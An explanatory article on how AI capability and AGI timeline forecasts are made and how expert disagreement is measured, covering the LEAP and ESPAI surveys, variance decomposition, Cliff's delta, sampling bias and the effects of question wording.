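# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities when experts disagree

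## What is being forecast, by whom, and what counts as uncertainty

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. It focuses mostly on the strongest general-purpose systems and on one milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Officials, investors and AI developers plan around these estimates. But the people best placed to make them give dates for AGI that are decades apart, and there is no accepted theory of machine intelligence that could settle their disagreement.

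### Systems, capabilities and benchmarks

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. The set of frontier systems changes quickly. Four laboratories released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and each briefly took top places in the rankings, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organization RAND. Most of today's frontier systems are large language models (LLMs) or descendants of them. LLMs are neural networks that developers first train to predict how a text continues and then adapt to follow instructions. A forecast about frontier AI in 2040 concerns systems that nobody has built yet and that may have a quite different design.

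A capability is a kind of task that a system can do to a stated standard when someone uses it well. The standard matters because a model that completes a task half the time may be far from completing it reliably. Skilled use matters because, as Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, a model will often fail at a task and then succeed once the user rewords the request. Just adding "think step by step" let models solve whole categories of math and reasoning problems that they otherwise got wrong. One failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that a capability is missing. A single success is also weak evidence that the capability is present, since the model may have memorized the example or the demonstrator may have picked the best of many tries.

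Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks give forecasters something definite to predict, but they become less informative over time. Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to the test. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A forecaster can predict a score correctly and still be wrong about the ability the test was designed to measure.

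Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or national security. The gaps between them can be decades long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so the lag for AI may not be the same, but some lag is likely. This explains part of the apparent disagreement between computer scientists, who usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists, who usually forecast its economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be correct.

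A forecast date for AGI carries very little information without a definition, and Sarma and colleagues list eight in circulation. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work. Another definition, which draws on psychometric testing, scores models across ten domains of human cognition and puts GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57%. Some forecasters prefer to ask about "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

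### Forecasts as probabilities

A bare prediction such as "AGI by 2035" is hard to use because it doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. A probability forecast expresses that confidence in numbers. For example, a forecaster might give these chances that an AI system will have passed a particular examination by the end of each year: 10% by 2027, 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 and 85% by 2050.

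If *T* is the year in which the event happens, the forecaster has sketched its cumulative distribution function, *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), which is the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. *F* can rise or stay level over time, but it can't fall. A quantile is the value of *t* at which *F* reaches a given probability. Here the 25th percentile is 2028 and the 75th is 2034. The 50th percentile, or median, is 2030, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The probability that the event happens within a range of years is the difference between two values of *F*. For 2031 to 2034, it is *F*(2034) − *F*(2030) = 0.25.

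The curve in the example stops at 85%, so the forecaster leaves a 15% chance that the first system passes after 2050 or that none ever does. The median is also not the most likely year, because 2028 alone has a 15% chance, while 2029 and 2030 share 25%, or 12.5% each if the forecaster divides it evenly. Technology forecasts tend to have this shape, with a hump in the early years and a long tail of later ones, so a newspaper that reports the median as "the date experts expect" leaves out most of the forecast.

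### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

A forecaster's range of years can reflect both chance and lack of knowledge, which statisticians call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Before a coin toss, no amount of study will improve on a 50% forecast. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the probability is still 50% for everyone else, but only because they haven't seen it. In AI forecasting, an earthquake that stops production at a major chip factory is close to pure chance from the forecaster's standpoint. Nobody yet knows whether present training methods can lead to AGI at all, but experiments can provide evidence. A single probability combines both kinds of uncertainty, so readers can't tell from "50% by 2030" alone whether it came from a careful model that includes some chance or from a forecaster who had little idea.

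The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from past records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can do neither. A champagne maker knows that a fairly constant share of the bottles will burst and can count the breakage as a business cost, but forecasters have no comparable record for the arrival of AGI.

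In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the modern definition of deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. Their definition also covers disagreement over how to value the outcomes, which matters more to policy than to forecasting. Two engineers who accept the same equation but lack one measurement face a shallower uncertainty, because they know what to measure. Two AI forecasters may disagree about the model itself, as when one extends the growth of computing power and the other believes that current methods will stall however much computing power they get. The average of their two dates would not follow from either model. Sarma and colleagues found similar disagreement among actual forecasters, who often differ widely on timelines and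 risk even when they share a training, an employer and a body of evidence.

Some philosophers and statisticians reply that probabilities are just degrees of belief, so a forecaster can always state one, even under deep uncertainty. They are right that a number is still an honest summary of what one person believes, and that people who have to act rely on some probability whether or not they write it down. But deep uncertainty removes much of the reason for anyone else to adopt that person's number.

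### The forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that this made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. The problem is worse for AGI, since nobody has a record of predicting it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of published forecasts by 80,000 Hours, concludes that there is no body of experts who can say when AGI will arrive, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

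AI researchers know in detail how the systems work and where they fail. But building AI systems takes different skills from predicting their progress, and surveys of researchers may draw too heavily on people who are optimistic about their own field. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models months before outsiders do, but their employers profit when investors have high expectations. Economists know how slowly firms adopt new tools, but their forecasts are usually about economic effects. Policy analysts follow regulation, export controls and conflict between states, any of which could slow AI development, but they mostly rely on others for technical knowledge.

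Many studies therefore also ask superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Their advantage is calibration, meaning that over many questions, events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Earlier research, much of it Tetlock's, showed that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of specialists when the question is well specified. It is less clear that this skill carries over to AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. A good general forecasting record and close knowledge of AI are both useful here, but few people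 have both. AI systems may also soon rival human forecasters of any kind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant gap between ten professionals and the ten best AI forecasting bots in a summer 2026 tournament.

### The disagreement in late 2026

The fullest regular source on what these groups believe is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

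For this wave the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

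The years are conditional on AGI coming this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8, the assumed chance that it does, gives a rough overall forecast.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, some years after the 2050 date that a quick reading would suggest. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers, and it may not match any panelist's own forecast.

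Technically, panelists were predicting a vote, because the question resolves according to whether more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists. This avoids having to test a system on every office job, which would be impossible, but it means the forecast is partly about the future opinions of a panel whose members will change long before 2100. The definition of AGI also varies slightly. A footnote to the published results describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires more skill than the question's wording does and sets no limit on cost.

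The groups' forecasts are closer together when a measurement decides the question, at least in the short run. LEAP also asked about the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median forecasts for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same groups expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

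Individual forecasts vary more than these medians. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). These targets differ from each other and from LEAP's, but the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The median LEAP answers imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's version by 2039, even though that version requires less skill. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the November forecast relied heavily on an estimate of recent progress that METR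 published after the LEAP wave had closed. The rest looks like real disagreement about how AI progress works.

That disagreement predates the current forecasts. Bowman wrote in 2023 that there were "few widely agreed-upon limits" to the capabilities that might emerge in future LLMs. Developers could already predict one broad measure of a model's performance with great precision. OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources. But developers could infer little from this measure about which skills would appear. Users did not discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step until months after its public release. Bowman compared paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box".

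Bowman was reporting views common among researchers in private laboratories, and acknowledged that many experts disagreed. In a spring 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 51% agreed that some important practical problems would need strong built-in structure designed by experts, such as symbolic systems or a universal grammar. This suggests the field was about evenly divided over whether its leading method would be enough. It does not show that half the field expected progress to stop early, because a person could agree with the statement and still expect LLMs to go a long way.

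## Measuring how far experts disagree

When 51% of a field agrees with a statement, the field is divided, but the figure doesn't show how far apart the two sides are. Probability forecasts allow a finer measurement. Researchers usually collect several quantiles from each expert, look at the raw spread of answers, and fit a full probability distribution to each expert's answers. They then average these into one pooled distribution and divide its variance into two parts. One part is within-expert uncertainty, or how wide a range each expert gives. The other is between-expert disagreement, or how far apart the experts' central forecasts are. A panel can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, ten economists might all expect growth of about 2%, with each allowing for anything from 0% to 4%. Or they might give ten different forecasts, with each economist confident to within half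 a percentage point.

### Two ways to collect forecasts

LEAP's 339 experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues sought out prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as heavily cited authors and staff at the leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. When a question concerns a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their answers in writing, and in the first three surveys the experts alone wrote more than 460,000 words.

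Experts receive about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. To score a quantile forecast, Murphy and colleagues use a rule that penalizes errors in the two directions differently. Let *q* be the forecast for the quantile at level τ (0.25 for the 25th percentile) and *y* the eventual outcome. The penalty is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

A 25th percentile forecast incurs a penalty of 7.5 if it is 10 points above the outcome and 2.5 if it is 10 points below. Raising *q* slightly increases the penalty at rate 1 − τ if the outcome falls below *q* and reduces it at rate τ if the outcome falls above. These effects balance when the chance of an outcome below *q* is τ, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true quantile. Prizes can weaken this incentive. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large rewards for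 top performers may encourage extreme forecasts, which would look like disagreement in the data. Researchers also can't score forecasts for 2040 until they know that year's outcome.

The other main source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. All of them had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Almost all the questions are the same as in the earlier rounds, held in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

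ESPAI mostly asks when milestones will become feasible. One milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, full automation of labor (FAOL), is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative distribution. A random half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave its probability by three fixed dates.

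ESPAI has many more respondents, but LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which helps show whether a new average means that people changed their minds or that different people replied. For the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' mean rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but some individuals changed their forecasts much more. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The experts' views also became more concentrated, with the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome growing from 38% to 53%.

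### Looking at the raw spread

The simplest measure of disagreement uses only the experts' median forecasts. It is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of those medians. For the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the median LEAP forecast was 18% and the interquartile range ran from 9% to 30%. So a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more.

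This range differs from another that Murphy and colleagues report for the same question, which describes the uncertainty of a typical expert. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. That range would stay the same width if all the experts agreed on the central forecast. The institute's published range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, is also of this kind, so it doesn't show how far the panelists' median years differ.

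A few enormous answers can distort the mean, so medians and percentile ranges summarize such forecasts better. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 ESPAI data. Among respondents who gave the year by which they thought FAOL had a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 20 to 200 years. The mean was about 784,000 years. For HLMI, the median was 20 years and the middle 70% ran from 7 to 50.

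A published chart can also make a divided panel look united. The usual ESPAI plots show an average curve inside a narrow band, which is the 95% confidence interval for the average. If 1,714 people disagreed widely, giving probabilities with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of their mean would still be less than one point. Grace and colleagues explain that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents had converged. Adamczewski replaced the band with one that covers the middle half of individual forecasts, because a band covering 95% of them would have filled almost the entire plot.

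Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast for full automation. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, and the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the median was 80% and the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, since people give much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

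A range doesn't show how the answers are distributed within it. For FAOL by 2040 and 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average in the middle would describe hardly any of these respondents. The HLMI answers were also skewed but never split this strongly.

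However, experts' probabilities can form two clusters even when their expected dates are evenly spread. Suppose 100 experts each expect FAOL in a different year from 2040 to 2139, and each is confident to within a few years. If asked how likely FAOL is by 2090, about half will answer close to 0% and half close to 100%. An analyst should therefore also plot each expert's median date before concluding that the field has divided into camps.

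### Turning three answers into a distribution

Three quantiles are enough to show a spread but not to calculate a variance, which depends on the whole distribution. Murphy and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to each expert's answers, adjusting it numerically until its quantiles are as close as possible to those the expert gave. For quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, they use a beta distribution, which can take many shapes. For quantities with a limit on only one side, they use a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail on the other side.

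When an expert gives only quartiles, the fitted distribution determines how probability is spread within the lowest and highest quarters, and the variance is very sensitive to this. For example, an expert might put the quartiles for the arrival of a technology at 5, 10 and 20 years from now. Suppose the fit starts at 0 years and spreads the probability evenly within each quarter. If the last quarter ends at 40 years, the standard deviation is 10.9 years. If it ends at 100 years, the standard deviation is 25.6 years and the variance is more than five times as large, although the expert's three answers have not changed.

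A fitted curve may also misrepresent a respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions to the ESPAI responses. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. Adamczewski found that when no gamma distribution fit all three of a respondent's answers, the method often matched two of them and gave almost no weight to the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

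The cause was the way the fit measured error, which was by squared differences in probability. On that measure, moving a forecast from 90% to 99.98% is about as bad as moving one from 50% to 60%. In terms of odds, it is far worse, because it turns a one-in-ten chance of failure into roughly one in several thousand. Adamczewski recommended log loss, which for a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *r* is

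−[*p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*)].

The measure of fit heavily penalizes a curve that treats an outcome as nearly certain when the respondent did not. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but replacing them barely changed the average curve for the whole survey. The choice of fit therefore matters much less for a pooled forecast than for claims about individual experts' beliefs or uncertainty.

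### Pooling and splitting the variance

The next step is to average the experts' distributions. If expert *i* has the cumulative distribution *F*ᵢ(*t*), the pooled distribution of *N* equally weighted experts is

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The linear pool averages the experts' probability distributions. An analyst can also take their median, which gives a different answer when opinion is skewed. The linear pool is convenient here because it is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. The outcome varies partly because each expert is unsure and partly because the experts' distributions differ.

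The law of total variance separates those two sources. If *Y* is the outcome and *I* is the randomly chosen expert,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*]).

The first term is the average of the experts' own variances, and the second is the variance of their means. Suppose three experts forecast the best AI system's score on a benchmark.

| Expert | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance of mean from 50 |
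|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 225 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Average | 50 | | 141.7 | 266.7 |

The within-expert variance is 141.7 and the between-expert variance is 266.7, for a total of 408.3. Disagreement therefore accounts for 65% of the total variance (266.7/408.3). The pool's standard deviation is the square root of the total, about 20 points, which is larger than any one expert's. Someone who consulted only expert A would get a different central forecast and half the spread.

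The same formula works for yes-or-no questions. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, a forecast of probability *p* has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If three experts say 10%, 50% and 90%, their variances are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.143. Their probabilities lie 0.4, 0 and 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the between-expert variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or 0.107. Disagreement therefore makes up 43% of the total variance of 0.25.

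That total would have been 0.25 for any panel with an average of 50%. If every panelist says 50%, they are all unsure, and all of the variance is within experts. If half say 0% and half say 100%, they are all certain, half of them are wrong, and all of the variance is between experts. The pooled probability is the same in both cases, so a survey report should also give the individual answers, or at least their spread.

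Across all the LEAP questions that let experts state a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A 49% share of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation about 70% as large as the whole panel's, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A policymaker who asks one typical expert for a range will therefore tend to see less uncertainty than there is across the panel.

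The balance varies with the question. The table gives pooled results for AI-assisted work hours, the share of US ride-hailing trips made in self-driving vehicles, and the share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

| Question | Year | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work hours | 2030 | 7.3%–34.6% | 47% |
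| Self-driving ride-hailing trips | 2027 | 2.7%–20.1% | 47% |
| | 2030 | 6.9%–46.2% | 47% |
| Sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.1%–6.8% | 59% |
| | 2030 | 2.4%–15.7% | 59% |
| | 2040 | 8.4%–53.8% | 52% |

Total uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead, but the share that comes from disagreement doesn't always grow. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, and the share from disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. For drug sales, that share was lower for 2040 than for 2030. The experts were further apart on 2040, but they were also less sure of their own answers.

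These percentages depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose one expert gives equal chances to a technology arriving in 1 year or in 4 years, and another gives equal chances to 16 or 64. Measured in years, the average within-expert variance is 289 and the between-expert variance is 352, so disagreement makes up 55% of the total. A forecaster who thinks in terms of exponential growth might instead count doublings of a single year, which turns the four dates into 0, 2, 4 and 6. The average within-expert variance is then 1 and the between-expert variance is 4, so disagreement makes up 80%. Neither scale is wrong, so a claim that disagreement makes up half the variance in a set of forecasts is incomplete without the unit, and shares from surveys that used different units are not comparable.

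Long tails affect this calculation too, because they raise an expert's variance and shift the mean. Careless answers also affect it, because a gap caused by a misread question or an extra zero counts as a difference of opinion.

Researchers can also use the same law to split a forecast by scenario, asking experts how likely rapid AI progress is and what they would expect if it happened. A single overall forecast from each expert could not separate these two sources of disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

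### Comparing groups

Comparing the medians of two groups shows which is higher but not how much the groups overlap. For this, Murphy and colleagues use a statistic called Cliff's delta. Pair every member of one group with every member of the other, count the pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher, subtract those in which it is lower, and divide by the total number of pairs:

δ = (number of pairs with *x* > *y* − number with *x* < *y*) / (total number of pairs).

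If three experts forecast 20, 30 and 50 and three members of the public forecast 10, 25 and 40, there are nine pairs. The expert is higher in six and lower in three, so δ is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. A value of 1 means that every expert's forecast is above every public forecast, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher.

Across LEAP questions where a higher or lower answer clearly indicates faster AI progress, δ was 0.16 for experts compared with the public. If there are no ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public in (1 + δ)/2 of pairs, or about 58%. The difference is statistically clear in a sample this large, but the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily.

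The gap between experts and the public varied within individual questions. Experts tended to give higher forecasts for self-driving trips in 2030, and the two groups differed most about how high the number might go (δ = 0.12 for the 25th percentile, 0.26 for the median and 0.35 for the 75th percentile). On AI-discovered drugs, the experts' median forecasts tended to be lower than the public's for 2027 (δ = −0.19) but higher for 2040 (δ = 0.28), perhaps because experts know how long it takes to test and approve a drug.

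Cliff's delta uses only the order of the forecasts, so converting them to another scale, such as from years to doublings, would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure how far apart the forecasts are. A forecast of 21% against one of 20% counts as much as 90% against 20%, so the statistic should appear next to the medians.

Differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the panel's disagreement must therefore be within professions. Knowing that someone is an economist does little to predict their forecast, and adding more economists would probably not change the panel's spread much.

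### Who was asked, and who replied

These calculations describe only the people who answered. LEAP's lists of potential experts contained about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten of the people approached joined the panel. Some panelists joined on a colleague's recommendation. The panelists differed from the original target group in ways that could affect their forecasts. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from advanced AI, compared with 14% of the target group. About 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of the target group.

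Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving underrepresented people more weight. If effective altruism were the only imbalance, each affiliated expert would count for 14/28, or half a person, and each of the others for 86/72, or about 1.2. In practice they adjust the weights repeatedly until the sample roughly matches the target group on several characteristics, including age, experience and continent. Weighting hardly changed the main results, which is good evidence that these imbalances did not produce them. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If people with strong opinions about AI were more willing, within every category, to spend 44 minutes a month on a survey (the median time for experts), the panel would exaggerate the disagreement in the field even after weighting. The published values of Cliff's delta don't use the weights.

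The disagreement a survey measures also depends on who is invited. ESPAI covers published AI researchers, so its spread of forecasts omits the views of economists and most policy specialists. LEAP covers more professions but favors prominent people.

### What experts think their colleagues believe

Experts may also misjudge how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 ESPAI respondents how far their view on the timing of HLMI differed from that of the typical AI researcher, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Dates in the same survey ranged widely, which suggests that some respondents thought their own view was more typical than it was. The comparison is loose, though, because the survey did not define "a moderate amount" in years.

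*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2022) reports the NLP Community Metasurvey, which was designed to measure such errors directly. The survey covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, and is the source of the 51% figure on built-in linguistic structure. Respondents stated whether they agreed with a series of contested claims and guessed what percentage of the other respondents would agree. For each claim, the average guess minus the true percentage measures how far respondents misjudged their community's views.

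One claim was that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that might become available this century. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. They underestimated support for linguistic structure. The survey took place months before ChatGPT's release, and opinion has probably changed since. Forecasters could still apply the same method to AGI dates by asking each expert to guess the panel's median and interquartile range.

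Surveys need to separate questions about AI from questions about what other experts will think, because the two are easily confused. For one LEAP question, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 20%. The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, and recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

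## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Two experts who expect the same future can seem to disagree because one of them misread a survey question. An analyst has to find out why forecasts differ before treating the difference as a dispute about AI. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2032 and another expects it in 2060. They may mean different things by AGI, or one may know of results that the other hasn't seen. They may agree on both but have different models of how AI develops, perhaps because only one thinks AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. Or they may have started from different beliefs about how often technologies change the world quickly. An analyst can test each of these explanations.

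| Source of disagreement | Test | Sign that this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Word the question more precisely, or give random halves of a panel different wordings | The forecasts change with the wording |
| The evidence | Let both sides study the same material and each other's arguments, then ask again | The forecasts move closer together |
| The model | Ask both sides to suppose that the same event has happened, then ask what follows | They still give different answers |
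| Prior beliefs | Ask how strongly each piece of evidence favors one view over the other | They agree about the evidence but still give different forecasts |

It is best to check the question's wording first, because ambiguity makes the other tests unreliable too. A person's model of AI is harder to separate from their prior beliefs, since it often depends on their general beliefs about the world.

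### Different questions

The best-known example comes from ESPAI. In the 2023 round, the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI (machines doing every task) and in 2116 for FAOL (machines doing every occupation). These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, which implies that FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Some researchers dispute that a job is no more than its tasks. Another possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a teacher and think of everything that might stand in the way. Forecasts from the same population of researchers can therefore yield a headline date in the 2040s or one in the next century. Adamczewski found evidence that the earlier date has been reported far more widely.

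Sarma and colleagues note that the gap was larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164. Expectations seem to have kept moving earlier after 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 round, includes "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents give years or probabilities. Among the ESPAI respondents who gave years, the median answer put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only a 10% chance within 50 years. Those two medians could lie on the same curve, but the first group also put a 10% chance at 40 years. A straight line between that group's two points gives about 23% at 50 years, more than double the other group's figure. The table shows the same comparison for HLMI, using the medians Adamczewski reports.

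| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance given directly | Chance implied by answers in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | about 77% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | about 23% |

For HLMI, the 50% point is 20 years away in one version of the question and 40 in the other. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. Nobody knows which version is closer to what the respondents believe, but analysts can avoid comparing a date from one kind of question with a date from the other.

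The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), presented the answers to LEAP's scenario question as probabilities, including a 28% chance of the slow scenario. But panelists had predicted what share of their colleagues would pick slow, moderate or rapid as best matching AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

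In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the survey's slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view, and the available choices might have biased their answers upward. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question's phrase "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the question was never meant to explore extreme outcomes, but agreed that the published results should have included the phrase.

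Bouchard also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks the probability of an eruption is 51% might therefore answer 100%. The LEAP author at first defended the use of probabilities. Asking about a future vote gives the institute something to score, so it can reward accurate answers. The institute had corrected its wording by 2 December 2025, after titotal took up the same objection.

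If a forecaster is sure that the panel will be unanimous and reports the share they expect on average, that share equals their probability. If the panel might split, the two numbers may differ. Two experts who expect exactly the same AI systems in 2030 could then answer 10% and 40% because they have different opinions of their fellow panelists, and an analyst would count the gap as a disagreement about AI.

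Bouchard also pointed to a more extreme case, from a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023. People who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave 1 in 15 million. The LEAP author replied that this mainly shows how hard it is to measure very low probabilities. That seems fair, and the effect is probably much smaller for a question about an AI benchmark.

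An analyst can easily reword a question for a random half of a panel, but needs another method to compare two individual forecasters. The analyst can describe hypothetical systems and ask each forecaster which ones would count as having the capability in question. For example, one system might do every office job at ten times the cost of a person, and another might do 90% of those jobs cheaply but fail at the rest. If the forecasters classify the systems differently, their dates are not yet comparable.

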